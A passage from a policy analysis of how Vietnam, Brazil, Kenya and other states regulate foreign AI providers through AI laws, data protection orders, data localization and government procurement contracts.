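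Trajano argues that the three states had moved from "late adopters to early movers" in governing AI. She thinks they could act quickly because years of blocking pornography and gambling sites had given them the legal powers and an established routine. The speed of the Philippine order and Globe's ready-made interception page support this view. She rejects the idea that religious conservatism explains the blocks, since other conservative societies did nothing similar. She concludes that meaningful AI regulation can begin with existing laws, before a country passes a comprehensive statute.

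That conclusion is right about speed but gives little information about results. The Lowy version appeared before any of the three countries had restored access. The RSIS version appeared after two had done so, but it does not examine what they received in return. Trajano also warns that when countries act alone, users may find ways around a block, harmful content may move to less regulated services, and companies may face a patchwork of rules that leaves people least protected where the rules are weakest.

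She wants the Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN) to agree on shared expectations, including risk assessments, safer design of image tools, rapid removal of harmful content and talks with regulators before a product launches. A common test would also help. The three governments could have agreed on a few hundred requests in Indonesian, Malay, Filipino and English, using images made with the consent of the people in them, and tested Grok on these requests before any government restored access. Testing for sexualised images of children would need separate legal safeguards, but a small regulator could run the rest. A common test would also have given xAI one standard to meet instead of three private conversations.

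## AI laws that place duties on foreign providers

Indonesia, Malaysia and the Philippines blocked Grok under general laws on obscenity, cybercrime and online services. Governments can use such laws once a product is causing trouble, but the laws rarely require a company to do anything before it puts an AI system on sale. Vietnam's Law 134/2025 does, and it took effect on 1 March 2026 after the National Assembly passed it on 10 December 2025. It is the first comprehensive AI law in force in Southeast Asia, according to Vietnam Investment Review's *Vietnam can lead the way in AI regulatory system* (2026). *New Law on Artificial Intelligence Takes Effect on 1 March 2026* (2026), by the law firm Rajah & Tann Asia, traces many of its concepts to the EU AI Act.

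### Whom Vietnam's law covers

Article 2 of Viet Nam's AI law covers Vietnamese and foreign organisations and individuals "participating in artificial intelligence activities in Viet Nam" (government portal's translation: VGP, *Viet Nam's Law on Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). Those activities are research, development, provision, deployment and use. The law excludes systems used only for defence, security and encryption.

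The October 2025 draft of Vietnam's AI law, in VIBonline's *Dự thảo Luật Trí tuệ nhân tạo* (2025), also covered foreign organisations whose AI work affected the market or users in Vietnam, wherever they did that work. The final Article 2 does not include that clause.

A company in Boston that sells an AI service to Vietnamese hospitals is probably still covered, because it provides the service in Vietnam. Article 14 supports this reading, since it requires some foreign providers to set up a contact point in the country, which would make little sense if the law covered only companies already there. It is less clear whether the law covers a Californian developer that rents its model to the Boston company. The developer's work affects Vietnamese patients, so the draft would have covered it, but it may never have dealt with anyone in Vietnam.

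The law makes the usual distinction between developers, providers and deployers, but it also counts as a developer anyone who fine-tunes part of a model and directly controls the technical methods, training data or parameters. This includes many local firms. For example, a start-up in Hanoi that downloads one of Alibaba's Qwen models and trains it further on Vietnamese medical notes becomes a developer too. The Vietnamese authorities could inspect the start-up's offices at short notice, but they would have to contact Alibaba in writing.

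### Risk classes and what they require

Providers must classify their own systems by risk before putting them into use. A system is high-risk if it could cause significant harm to life, health, legal rights, the public interest or national security. It is medium-risk if it could confuse or manipulate people who do not realise they are dealing with AI or looking at its output. All other systems are low-risk.

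The government has also published a list of high-risk systems (Báo Điện tử Chính phủ's *Danh mục hệ thống trí tuệ nhân tạo có rủi ro cao* (2026)). It contains 46 systems, according to Viet Nam News' *Government releases list of 'high-risk' AI systems* (2026). The law also provides for a list of high-risk systems that need a certificate from an outside body before use.

| | High risk, certificate required | Other high risk | Medium risk | Low risk |
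|---|---|---|---|---|
| Notice to the ministry | Required | Required | Required | Not required |
| Check before use | By an outside body | By the provider or an outside body | None | None |
| Foreign provider's presence in Vietnam | Commercial presence or authorised representative | Legal contact point | None | None |
| Official monitoring | Periodic inspection, or on signs of a violation | Periodic inspection, or on signs of a violation | Reports, sampling or independent assessment | After incidents or complaints, or when safety requires it |

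A general chatbot such as ChatGPT would probably count as medium-risk, unless its provider offers it for one of the listed uses. The provider would have to notify the Ministry of Science and Technology, make sure users know they are talking to a machine, and put machine-readable marks on any audio, images and video the chatbot generates. These marks are a level 3 effect, and a regulator can check for them fairly easily because they are a fixed feature. The provider would not need a contact in Vietnam, because that duty applies only to high-risk systems. Indonesia's registration rule is broader in this respect.

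The translations differ on how officials monitor medium-risk systems. VGP's version uses "random sampling inspections", which could mean checking the paperwork of a few providers. The version on a Vietnamese legal database, the National Assembly of Vietnam's *Law on Artificial Intelligence* (2025), uses "sample testing", which sounds more like sending a chatbot requests and reading its answers. Only that kind of testing would show whether a provider had changed how its chatbot behaves.

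The law would do little to enforce the imaginary election rule. Article 7 prohibits developing, providing or using AI for the purpose of creating false content that could seriously harm national security or public order. It also prohibits using simulated people or events to deceive the public deliberately and systematically, if this causes serious harm. Neither ban would cover a quotation that a chatbot invents by mistake, because both require intent. The government could instead use the clause on false content against critics, since it would help decide what threatens public order and has already made Facebook restrict "anti-state" posts.

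### One hospital system, step by step

Suppose the Boston company sells a triage system that reads a nurse's notes and ranks patients by how urgently they need a doctor. The company rents the underlying model from the developer in California, and a hospital in Da Nang wants to buy the system.

The Boston company is the provider and the hospital is the deployer. If the system was already running in Vietnam before 1 March 2026, both have until 1 September 2027 to comply, because the law gives existing systems in health, education and finance 18 months. If the hospital starts using it after 1 March 2026, they get no extra time.

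The company first classifies the system. A wrong ranking could kill someone, so the company would presumably choose high-risk. It prepares a file justifying its choice and notifies the ministry through the government's national AI portal. The hospital can rely on this classification, but if it modifies the system in a way that creates new or greater risks, the two must reclassify it together.

The company must then show that the system meets the law's requirements through a conformity assessment. If the system is on the certification list, an outside body has to examine it, and the company needs either a business presence or an authorised representative in Vietnam. If the system is not on the list, the company can assess it itself and name a contact point. For a small foreign firm, the first route could mean months of work, and the second could mean a few weeks of paperwork and a contract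 with a law office in Hanoi.

The assessment covers duties that last as long as the system is in use. The company must manage risks, keep technical records and logs, and design the system so that people can supervise and override it. Nam Dương explains in *How is the high-risk artificial intelligence system managed from May 2026* that a government decree requires risk management to match the system's purpose, scale and level of risk. The company must also manage its training data "within technical capacity", a phrase that may excuse it from auditing data that only the Californian developer holds.

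Human supervision is the duty most likely to change the product. If the system previously sent patients straight to a queue, the company might add a screen where a nurse confirms or changes each ranking. That would be a level 3 effect and would not require changing the model.

If the system misreads a regional expression for numbness and a man having a stroke waits three hours, the hospital has to record the incident and report it promptly. The company has to fix, suspend or recall the system and notify the authorities, who can also order a suspension, a recall or a new assessment. Vietnam therefore has a reporting duty that Schwab and colleagues, whose sample did not include Vietnam, found only in the EU.

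Developers have the same duty after an incident, but the Boston company would probably have to fix the problem. It could add the expression to its instructions, write a rule that moves any mention of numbness up the list, or rent a different model. Only the developer in California could retrain the original model.

Investigators may face the same difficulty. Under Article 14, providers of high-risk systems do not have to disclose source code, detailed algorithms or parameters in their ordinary explanations to officials. During an inspection, however, Article 28 requires the organisations involved to hand over logs, training data and other information needed to find the cause. The Boston company has the logs but not the training data. If the developer refuses to provide the data, Vietnam has no obvious way to obtain it.

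Under Article 29, the hospital pays the patient's compensation even if everyone followed the rules. It can then seek reimbursement from the company or the developer, subject to their contracts. The only exceptions are for harm caused entirely by the victim's own deliberate act and for emergencies or events beyond anyone's control.

Under this rule, the hospital pays first because Vietnamese courts can reach it most easily, which gives it a strong reason to bargain. Before buying, it can demand test results in Vietnamese, a promise of reimbursement, a right to cancel and a clause sending disputes to arbitration. The United States and Vietnam both belong to the 1958 New York Convention, under which courts enforce arbitration awards made abroad. The hospital could therefore collect an award from the company's money in Boston, even though a ministry could not collect a fine there. A large hospital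 group might get such terms from a small provider, but it would have much less chance with the developer of a frontier model.

### What Vietnam has enforced so far

As of early December 2026, there appear to be no publicly known penalties against foreign AI companies under the law. It is too early to call this a failure, because the government was still building the system for most of the year.

| Date | What happened or is due |
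|---|---|
| 1 March 2026 | The law takes effect |
| 1 May 2026 | Decree 142, the first detailed guidance, takes effect |
| Early July 2026 | The government publishes the list of high-risk systems |
| 28 August 2026 | The ministry opens the AI portal |
| 1 March 2027 | Deadline for most systems already in use when the law took effect |
| 1 September 2027 | Deadline for such systems in health, education and finance |

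Tilleke & Gibbins' *Vietnam Takes Major Step in AI Governance with New Guiding Decree* (2026), a law firm's account of Decree 142, notes that Vietnam's AI law had left many practical requirements to later rules. Providers had a definition of high risk but no official list to check during the law's first four months, and for almost six months they had to notify the ministry through a portal that had not officially opened.

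A chatbot that was running in Vietnam before March 2026 has until 1 March 2027 to comply with the country's AI law. The law does not specify whether the chatbot keeps this extra time when the provider replaces the underlying model, as leading providers now do every few months. If each new model counts as a new system, some providers may have already missed the deadline. If it doesn't, a company could run a much more capable model under an exemption meant for its predecessor. The authorities can suspend an existing system at any time if they find that it risks serious harm.

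The portal may eventually make enforcement easier to judge. It receives classification notices and incident reports and publishes how the authorities have dealt with violations, according to Báo Điện tử Chính phủ's *Cổng thông tin một cửa về trí tuệ nhân tạo* (2026). If officials use it as planned, outsiders will be able to count the cases against local and foreign firms, which they could not do with the slowdown of Facebook in 2020.

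The size of the fines is still uncertain. The law leaves the government to set them, and in November 2026 the government issued Decree 401 on violations in the "digital technology industry". The decree's maximum fine for an organisation is 200 million dong, less than $8,000 (Báo Điện tử Chính phủ, *Vi phạm hành chính trong lĩnh vực công nghiệp công nghệ số*, 2026). It takes effect on 22 December (Vietnam Briefing, *Vietnam Decree 401*, 2026).

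Decree 401 probably does not punish breaches of the AI law. The offences that the government's newspaper describes include withholding data from an industry database and obstructing lawful technology work. The AI law also repealed the AI chapter of the older digital technology statute. But the decree gives some idea of what Vietnam considers a normal penalty in this field. If a company were certain to be fined $8,000, the formula for its choice would justify spending at most that much on compliance, which would hardly cover translating the documents.

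Foreign companies have more reason to fear a suspension. The authorities can suspend a system whose provider classified it dishonestly, and Vietnam could also slow a service, as it did with Facebook. For the triage company, L would be the loss of its Vietnamese hospital contracts. The state may not need to block anything, because it can order the hospitals to stop using the system.

### Laws and bills in Latin America and Africa

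Six other countries have prominent AI laws or proposals, and Peru is the only one of them with a general AI law in force. Its parliament passed Law 31814 in 2023, and the government issued the detailed regulation in September 2025. The regulation bans some uses, such as manipulation, and sets duties for others that it classes as high-risk. It appears to have no fines of its own, so a foreign developer that broke it would face penalties only from bodies such as the data protection authority, under their existing powers.

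Brazil's Bill 2338 would be much stronger. The Senate passed it in December 2024 and sent it to the Chamber of Deputies, but it had not become law by the end of July 2026, when Schwab and colleagues finished collecting texts. The Senate's version divides duties among developers, distributors and deployers according to risk. Unlike most of these proposals, it also has separate rules for developers of general-purpose systems that could pose systemic risks, including testing and documentation before release.

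The Senate's text allows fines of up to R$50 million per violation, or about $9 million at the exchange rate when X paid its fines in 2024. More importantly, it lets the authorities suspend a system, which a foreign developer would have good reason to take seriously after the suspension of X. However, companies do not have to comply with the text until the Chamber acts.

Chile's bill has a clause like the one Vietnam dropped. The version the government introduced in 2024 would cover providers and deployers based abroad whenever people use their system's output in Chile, a rule taken from the EU Act. The largest fines would be 20,000 monthly tax units, or roughly $1.5 million. That is less than the filter costs in the invented market, and far too little to make a company retrain a model. The bill was still pending in July 2026.

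The Kenyan and Nigerian bills were also pending then. Kenyan testers could send their evidence to the country's proposed AI commissioner, but the commissioner would face the same problem as the ministry in Hanoi if a developer had no staff, money or representative in Kenya.

Angola's draft AI law would bring algorithms designed abroad under the jurisdiction of Angolan courts. This is an unusually direct claim of the power to set rules for foreign developers, but it would not make those rules easier to enforce. If an Angolan judge ruled against a developer in California, Angola could enforce the ruling only if the developer had assets it could seize or a service it could block within the country.

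### Rules for uses rather than abilities

Most of these duties depend on how people use a system. Under Vietnam's law, the same model could be high-risk when used to rank patients and medium-risk when used to write poems. The law has no class for models with dangerous abilities, and it mentions general-purpose models only as a technology the state wants to build and master.

Legislators have good reasons to regulate AI by how it is used. A ministry can find out which hospitals use a triage system, and doctors can judge whether its rankings make sense. To regulate a model by its abilities, the ministry would have to test what a skilled attacker could do with it, which requires experts and often the developer's cooperation.

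But some dangers are not tied to any listed use. If a general chatbot helped someone design a cyberattack, Vietnam could prosecute the attacker for misusing AI and require the provider to deal with the incident, though only after the harm had occurred. The provider would have had no specific duty to test beforehand whether the chatbot could help with cyberattacks, unless it counted as high-risk for some other reason. For such dangers, Vietnam still depends on the developer's own safeguards and on rules that the EU or the United States might impose.

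### The dispute over copying European law

The Center for Data Innovation, part of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), an American think tank, argued in January 2026 that copying EU-style rules burdens poorer countries and their local firms. Under Vietnam's law, for example, a Hanoi start-up and a Californian developer have many of the same duties, but the developer can spread the cost of lawyers and documents over customers worldwide. The developer can also leave Vietnam or wait to see whether anyone enforces the law, options the start-up doesn't have.

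A country that copies another's AI law also needs the institutions that law relies on. Vietnam needs certification bodies that can examine a medical AI system, inspectors who can read its logs and hospitals that can negotiate over liability. If these are scarce, local products may wait months for a certificate while people keep using foreign chatbots that don't need one.

Vietnam has tried to reduce this burden. Article 25 promises small firms and start-ups free document templates, self-assessment tools, advice, and help with the cost of conformity assessments. Most low-risk systems need no paperwork in advance, and providers of many high-risk systems can do their own assessments. Whether this is enough will depend on the money available and how many products the 46 entries cover in practice. With most deadlines still ahead, there is no good measure of what the law has cost local firms or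 how many products it has delayed.

Supporters of such laws can reply that a country with no AI developers of its own has no other formal power over the companies whose models its citizens use. Without a statute, it can only ask a company for test results, a local contact or a report after an accident, and the company can refuse.

The reply is too broad, since governments and courts acted against Grok, Meta and X without a general AI law. An AI law can add a duty to act before anyone is hurt and a rule about who pays afterwards. These advantages are much stronger for the triage system, which a Vietnamese hospital has to buy and take responsibility for, than for a chatbot on a private phone.

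A country could therefore copy less of the European law and still keep much of its value. It might require any AI service with many users, including general chatbots, to have a local contact and report incidents, and require outside certification only for a few uses such as triage. This would shift some duties from small local firms to the largest foreign providers. It would also reverse an odd result of Vietnam's law, under which a foreign company with one hospital customer may need a representative in the country while the provider of a chatbot with millions of users may not.

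## Data protection orders and data localization

Few countries in the three regions have a general AI law in force, but many have data protection laws, and companies use personal data both to train chatbots and to run them. Governments can regulate that data through data protection orders and data localization, which people often confuse. A data protection order restricts how a company may use personal data, for example by forbidding it to train a model on that data. Data localization is a legal duty to store or process certain data inside the country. Meta could meet a localization requirement by keeping every Brazilian post on a server in São Paulo, and still violate a data protection order by training a model on those posts.

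### Brazil's order to Meta

In May 2024 Meta announced that it might use Brazilians' public posts, photos and captions for its generative AI features, and its new privacy policy took effect on 26 June. On 2 July the ANPD, Brazil's data protection authority, ordered Meta to stop using personal data to train its models. The Brazilian Report (2024) reported a daily fine of R$50,000 (about $8,800) for disobeying.

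The Future of Privacy Forum's *Processing of Personal Data for AI Training in Brazil* describes the authority's reasons. Meta had relied on "legitimate interest", a legal ground that lets a company use personal data without consent if it respects people's rights and expectations. The ANPD doubted that this ground was enough, because posts can reveal a person's religion, politics or sexuality, and Brazilian law usually requires consent to use such data. People who had posted for friends and family, sometimes years earlier, also could not have expected Meta to train a model on their posts.

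The ANPD also objected that Meta had treated Brazilians worse than Europeans. Meta had told European users about the change by email and in its apps, while Brazilians had to find it in the company's online privacy centre and then go through eight steps to reach the opt-out form. Meta had not explained how the training served the best interests of children, as Brazilian law requires.

Meta asked the ANPD to reconsider. The ANPD refused on 10 July because Meta had described new safeguards without giving dates or evidence for them. But it gave Meta five more working days to certify that it had stopped, accepting that the company could not do so by the original deadline.

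Meta also paused the rollout of its AI assistant in Brazil in response to the ban, according to the news site TRPlane. The order covered training and did not require Meta to withdraw any product. The pause may have been a precaution or a way to pressure the ANPD. Brazilians temporarily lost access to a service as a result, a level 2 effect that the ANPD had not asked for.

On 30 August the authority approved Meta's compliance plan and lifted most of the ban. Meta started notifying users on 3 September, according to the Business and Human Rights Resource Centre. The table shows how the case changed the training data.

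| Data | Under Meta's June policy | After 30 August |
|---|---|---|
| Adults' public posts | Meta could use them unless the user completed a long opt-out process | Meta can use them after 30 days' notice, with a shorter opt-out process and with safeguards against identifying people |
| Data of people under 18 | Meta could use it | Meta may not use it |
| Any data Meta used before the order | Meta could keep using it | The decision does not settle what happens to it |

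The daily fine was probably not Meta's main reason for complying. If Meta had defied the order for all 59 days, it would have owed R$2.95 million (about $520,000), or half a cent for each of its 102 million active Facebook users in Brazil. The change also took little work, since Meta had already designed notices for Europeans. There is still strong evidence that Brazil's order caused the change, because Meta fixed the specific faults that the ANPD had identified. The ANPD also insisted on a plan with dates, whereas Nigeria's data commission dropped its fine on Meta in return for a promise of best endeavours.

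The exclusion of minors' data is unusual because it affects the training of a model that people in other countries may also use. But users probably would not notice the absence of a few million Brazilian posts. The ANPD also cannot check from outside whether Meta has excluded minors' data, and the decision lifting the ban does not explain how Meta would do it. Excluding all of it would be hard because some children give a false age and many adults post pictures of their children.

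The main investigation remained open after the ban was lifted. The ANPD completed no sanction proceedings in 2025, according to its annual report, *Relatório Anual Circunstanciado 2025* (2026). The six it completed in 2024 had taken an average of 609 days, long enough for a developer to release several new models. Brazil has since made the ANPD a full regulatory agency and authorised hundreds of new posts. In August 2026 the ANPD (2026) fined TikTok R$153.7 million for failing to protect children's data, 52 times what Meta would have owed for defying the 2024 order.

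The ANPD also acted against X in December 2024, giving it five days to stop training AI on minors' data, according to Digital Policy Alert. It told X to remove the phrase "for any purpose" from its terms and to clarify whether its data protection assessments applied to Brazil. X had written those assessments for the EU, the United Kingdom and a few neighbouring states, which is the kind of Europe-only documentation that Christoph expected from AI companies.

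In January 2026, the ANPD, federal prosecutors and the national consumer secretariat recommended that X stop Grok from making and spreading sexual images of people without their consent, according to Moraes's *The Grok case in Brazil*. X had announced its worldwide restriction on Grok six days earlier, so the recommendation cannot have caused it.

### Deleting data that a company already has

Kenya's High Court went further than the ANPD and ordered a foreign company to erase data it had already collected. Worldcoin, a project co-founded by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, gave people a digital identity and cryptocurrency in exchange for scans of their irises. The Katiba Institute, a Kenyan civil society group, challenged it in court. On 5 May 2025, Justice Roselyne Aburili ruled that Worldcoin had not properly assessed privacy risks and that offering cryptocurrency had made people's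 consent invalid, allAfrica reported.

The judge banned further collection and gave Worldcoin seven days to delete the Kenyan data under the supervision of the Data Protection Commissioner, according to the law firm Michalsons. The commissioner's office later said the company had erased all the iris scans from 2023, RegTech Africa reported in *Worldcoin deletes Kenyans’ biometric data after court ruling*.

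The High Court of Kenya's judgment in *Republic v Tools for Humanity Corporation (US)* (2025) names companies in the United States, the Cayman Islands and the British Virgin Islands. A Kenyan court would have had trouble collecting money from any of them. But Worldcoin needed scanners and staff in Kenya to sign people up, so it could not ignore the court and carry on from abroad, as a chatbot provider can.

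Worldcoin also had a simpler task than a model developer would, because it could delete the scans like any other files. If a company has already trained a model on personal data, deleting the data doesn't change the model's parameters. Reliably removing what the model learned from the data may require retraining it without that data, which would cost far more than any fine in these cases.

An order therefore works best before training starts, as a Brazilian judge recognised in a copyright dispute. Meta's new terms for businesses were due to take effect on 20 November 2026, and three press associations said they would make news outlets give Meta free access to their content to stay on its platforms. On 3 November the judge in São Paulo ordered Meta not to collect the outlets' content for training, accepting that the harm would be "irreversible" once Meta had collected it. The Straits Times'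 *Court orders Meta to halt training on Brazilian media content* (2026) reports a fine of R$1 million a day, 20 times the ANPD's fine in 2024. The order is preliminary, and the judge issued it before hearing from Meta.

### Laws on where data must stay

Vietnam, Indonesia, Nigeria and Rwanda all have localization rules, but they apply to different data and allow different exceptions.

| Country and rule | What must stay in the country | Main exception |
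|---|---|---|
| Vietnam, Decree 53 of 2022 | Data about users, such as account details and contacts | Foreign companies may store it abroad unless someone uses their service to break the cybersecurity law and they fail to cooperate with the authorities |
| Indonesia, Government Regulation 71 of 2019 | Systems and data of public bodies | Private companies may store data abroad if officials can still supervise them and get access |
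| Nigeria, guidelines on local content in information technology | Government data | The technology agency may approve storage abroad |
| Rwanda, Law 058 of 2021 | Personal data | The supervisory authority may issue a certificate allowing storage abroad |

Rwanda's rule is the broadest because it covers nearly every conversation with a chatbot, but a company with the right certificate can keep its servers where they are, so the rule has only a level 1 effect on that company. Vietnam has used localization more as a threat. Under the decree, a foreign company that refuses to cooperate may have to move its data and open a local office. Vietnam has since replaced the cybersecurity law behind the decree, so the details may have changed.

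A foreign company could probably offer a chatbot to the public in all four countries without a local server, as long as it cooperated with officials and obtained Rwanda's certificate. The Indonesian and Nigerian rules matter much more when a ministry wants to use the chatbot.

Vietnam's AI law also restricts where some AI systems can run. Article 16(5) covers "important artificial intelligence systems in essential sectors" that are on a list drawn up by the prime minister. These systems must run on national AI infrastructure "to ensure safety, security, and controllability", according to the translation in Viet Nam News' *Law on Artificial Intelligence (Part 2)* (2026). Under the article, that infrastructure includes facilities built by companies, so a private data center might qualify. The number of foreign products affected will depend on the list.

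If the list included the Boston company's triage system, the Californian developer of the underlying model would have to install a copy of the model's parameters in Vietnam. The developer might refuse, since anyone who copied them would have its most valuable product. The Boston company could then switch to an open-weight model and run it on the national infrastructure. The clause can therefore lead a hospital to use another model, which may be better or worse at ranking patients, but it cannot change how the Californian model behaves.

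### What happens when a hosted model moves

When a user in Hanoi asks a hosted chatbot a question, the service goes through roughly five steps:

1. The user's phone sends the question to the provider's servers.
2. Filters check the question, and software adds the provider's standing instructions.
3. Chips that hold a copy of the model's parameters compute an answer.
4. Filters check the answer before it goes back to the phone.
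5. The provider stores a record of the conversation.

A rule about storage may change only step 5. The provider can still send the question to Singapore or California for an answer, then keep the record in Vietnam. A rule about processing also moves steps 2 to 4 into the country, so the provider has to install a copy of the model on chips there. The copy has the same parameters as the original, so if the provider doesn't change the instructions and filters, the chatbot will invent as many quotations from election candidates as before. The training that taught it to answer this way took place earlier, usually abroad.

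Local storage can make breaches easier to detect. If the regulator could lawfully search the stored conversations, it could find breaches too rare to show up in a test of a few hundred prompts. It would still need people or software to recognise them.

Local equipment also gives the state something to seize. In the hypothetical market used earlier, the company faced a one-in-two chance of losing $20 million, so it would spend up to $10 million to comply. If it also risked losing $10 million worth of its own servers in the country at the same odds, it would spend up to $15 million. A provider that rents servers from a cloud company would have none of its own to lose.

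The state could also switch off the local machines, but the provider could then serve the same users from another country, so the state would still need telecom operators to block the service. The provider can also usually disable its own software from abroad, in which case the country would still have working chips but would lose access to the chatbot.

*AI Infrastructure Sovereignty* (2026) defines sovereignty in practice as operational control, meaning the ability to observe a system, make and check decisions about it, and act on those decisions. This is a more useful test than the system's location. A ministry has little operational control over servers in its own capital if a foreign company runs them. It has more if a local operator runs the model, can read its logs and can change its filters. An order to that operator could produce a level 3 effect.

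AI companies offer some local storage and processing in the three regions, mainly to organisations. In May 2025, OpenAI announced that eligible business customers could store their data in Singapore. In November 2025, Microsoft said it would offer to process Copilot requests within Malaysia and South Africa during 2026. People using free chatbots generally can't choose where their data is stored or processed.

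Cloud companies promote similar products as "sovereign" services. According to *The Commodification of AI Sovereignty* (2026), they promise European customers that keeping data within EU borders will give Europe more control over it. The paper also argues that these companies have claimed control at some times and given it up at others to manage their legal liability. A regulator in Jakarta could run into the same problem if the foreign provider and its local partner each said the other controlled the logs.

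### Where the computers are

Many countries lack the chips to run an advanced model, so a local processing requirement could not be met even if the developer agreed to it. A global census of public cloud computing for AI, by Lehdonvirta, Wú and Hawkins, divides the world into three groups. *Sustainability-Constrained Workload Orchestration for Sovereign AI Infrastructure* (2026) summarizes them as a "Compute North" with enough computing to develop AI, a "Compute South" with enough mainly to run finished models, and a "Compute Desert" with no meaningful capacity.

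A country in the Compute South could host a copy of a foreign model but would struggle to train a rival. In a Compute Desert, a strict local-processing rule would amount to a ban until someone built a suitable data center. Cai and Guan cite a count of about 260 data centers in Africa, but fewer could host a model, since many data centers only store files or run websites.

Foreign companies also own much of the equipment. Amazon, Microsoft and Google control two-thirds of the global cloud market, according to *The Commodification of AI Sovereignty*. A government that requires local processing may therefore send its citizens' data to a data center that is in the country but belongs to an American company and runs on chips that a local firm could not easily replace.

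### What localization costs

Storing conversations is cheap. If each of Brazil's 215 million daily ChatGPT messages and its answer together took up five kilobytes, a day's conversations would total about one terabyte, which fits on a single ordinary disk. Answering those messages would take many expensive chips, along with power and cooling. *The Environmental Cost of Digital Sovereignty* (2026) treats computing as the part of AI sovereignty with the largest physical footprint.

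The most striking estimates of the economic damage come from Bhatti (2026), in *How the Brussels Effect Hinders Innovation in the Global South*, the Center for Data Innovation's paper against copying European rules. It cites a study of restrictions on data flows between 2013 and 2018, which attributes these changes to them:

| Country | Gross output | Productivity | Prices |
|---|---|---|---|
| South Africa | −9.1% | −3.7% | +1.9% |
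| Indonesia | −7.8% | −3.2% | +1.6% |

Both economies grew over those years, so the output figures can only be estimates of how much larger each economy would have been without the restrictions. All three effects are between 16 and 19 percent larger in South Africa than in Indonesia, which suggests that the study applied one general formula to both countries instead of measuring each effect separately. The EU's GDPR took effect only in the final year of the period, so it cannot have caused much of the damage, although Bhatti presents the figures as a cost of rules like it. None of the figures isolates the cost of localizing a chatbot.

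Bhatti's point about scarce capacity is more convincing. Malaysia rejected almost 30 percent of data center applications in the last five months of 2024 because of the strain on water and electricity supplies. In much of Africa, computing is scarce, so a rule that reserves some of it for compliance leaves less for local firms. Bhatti cites a count of nearly 100 localization measures in 40 countries by early 2023. American diplomats have lobbied against such rules.

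### Who else can read the conversations

Local storage also makes it easier for the state to spy on its citizens. People tell chatbots about their illnesses, debts and opinions of the government. A company that keeps these conversations in California can fairly safely refuse a request from the Vietnamese police, but its staff in Hanoi could risk arrest if they refused. Encryption only partly helps, because the provider has to decrypt a question to answer it.

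Supporters of localization reply that storing data abroad exposes it to other governments. Under the CLOUD Act of 2018, American authorities can demand data that an American company controls, even if it is stored in another country. Kenyans have little influence over how American courts apply that law, but they can go to their own courts, as the Katiba Institute did over Worldcoin.

The reply is stronger in Kenya than in Vietnam, where people have much less chance of winning a case against the police. It also leaves out the CLOUD Act, which would still let American authorities demand Kenyan conversations if an American company moved them to a server in Nairobi. The move would make the conversations easier for the Kenyan police to obtain. To keep the data from American authorities, Kenya would need an operator that American law does not cover.

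Regulators can get some of the benefit without requiring all conversations to stay in the country. To check compliance with the imaginary election law, a regulator needs to see what the chatbot said about candidates, but not who asked. The provider could remove account details before handing over a random sample of conversations, though some people will have given their names in the conversations themselves.

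## Government procurement and duties on local businesses that use AI

A government office that is buying a chatbot can require a random sample of its conversations in the contract and refuse to sign without it, whereas a regulator may have to go to court to get one. The state controls its own budget and officials, so it needs no special power over a company abroad to do this. It can also impose duties on the banks, hospitals and shops it already regulates, which then have to demand changes from their suppliers.

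### A public purchase, step by step

Suppose the electoral commission in the country with the imaginary election law wants a chatbot that explains how to vote. A local firm offers one that runs on a Californian developer's model, to which the firm has added its own instructions and filters.

The commission starts with the tender, the document that tells bidders what to offer. Requiring an "accurate and ethical" chatbot would be almost useless, because every bidder could promise one. A better tender would require that the chatbot not invent quotations from candidates in any official language, and would state that the commission will test this. Bidders should also have to name the model and version they plan to use.

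Bidders then send evidence. The developer's safety report may cover only English or an older version of the model, so the commission could publish sample prompts in local languages and ask bidders for the model's answers.

Before accepting the product, the commission runs a different set of prompts that no bidder has seen. As before, finding no breaches on 299 varied prompts in one language would suggest a breach rate below 1 percent. If the chatbot fails, the firm can rewrite its instructions, add a filter or rent a different model, and try again.

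The contract has to ensure that this result still holds after the sale. The firm should announce any change of model in advance, so that the commission can repeat the test before voters get the new version. It should also keep logs, hand over samples and let an outside auditor inspect its filters. The commission needs the right to take its data and instructions to another supplier. Without that right, it may not dare to cancel the contract a month before an election.

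Finally, the commission can refuse to pay. Suppose the chatbot costs $400,000 a year, in four equal instalments, and the commission pays each one only if the chatbot passes a new test. A $30,000 filter is then worth building, because a single failure would cost the supplier $100,000. Unlike a regulator trying to collect a fine from abroad, the commission already has the money, and the supplier would have to sue for it. Kenya's procurement act of 2015 also gives buyers a performance security of up to 10 percent of the contract's value, which they can claim if the supplier fails.

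| Contract term | What the supplier is likely to do | Effect on the chatbot's answers |
|---|---|---|
| Pass an output test before each payment | Change the instructions or filters, or switch models | Direct |
| Repeat the test before any update | Delay or correct the update | Prevents them from getting worse |
| Keep logs and allow audits | Store records and open them to inspection | None, unless the buyer acts on what it finds |
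| Do not train on the buyer's data | Keep the data out of future training | Probably too small to notice |
| Compensate the buyer for harm | Buy insurance or raise the price | None directly |
| Declare that the system is ethical | Sign the declaration | None |

A promise of compensation mostly moves the risk to the local firm, which cannot retrain the model and may go bankrupt before paying. The promise could still encourage the firm to choose a safer model.

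Even a successful test changes only the product that the commission bought. A voter who asks ordinary ChatGPT about a candidate gets the same answer as before, so the effect is narrower than at level 3.

### Bidding terms in Chile and cloud rules in Brazil

In 2022, ChileCompra, Chile's public purchasing agency, issued standard bidding terms for data science and AI projects, which it developed with Universidad Adolfo Ibáñez. The OECD's *Formato tipo de bases administrativas para la adquisición de proyectos* describes them as unprecedented in Latin America. The terms contain ethical requirements that public buyers are to demand, and suppliers must meet, when the state buys services such as user profiling, fraud detection or predictive models. Colombia's Universidad de los Andes classifies the terms as model contract clauses, which bind a supplier once it signs a contract containing them.

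The terms suit models that a supplier builds for one agency. The World Privacy Forum (2024) describes a model that SUSESO, Chile's social security regulator, uses to help resolve claims about work-related mental illness, and a project to audit it for bias and transparency. The model uses classification trees, which sort claims by applying a series of simple tests. Whoever maintains such a model can usually retrain it on an ordinary computer, so a clause about bias could lead to changes in the model itself. The same clause would have much less effect on a chatbot built on GPT or Claude, because the bidder could change only the layers around the model.

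International organisations also run some public AI purchases. The Organization of Ibero-American States (OEI, 2025) invited bids to supply Chile's education regulator with an AI platform that would give school leaders personalised recommendations based on regulatory, financial and operating data. A later tender (OEI, 2026) has separate sections on responsible AI, security incident notification, personal data, and the declaration and validation of software. A software declaration could be especially useful if it names the underlying model, because a buyer that does not know which model it has cannot tell when to test it again.

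Brazil's federal rules for government cloud services, which the president's security office issued in 2021, deal mainly with data. They set hosting requirements and require agencies to include a contract clause that forbids the provider from using agency information for advertising or to improve AI. The clause can keep government files out of a future model's training data, but an agency would struggle to check whether the provider complied.

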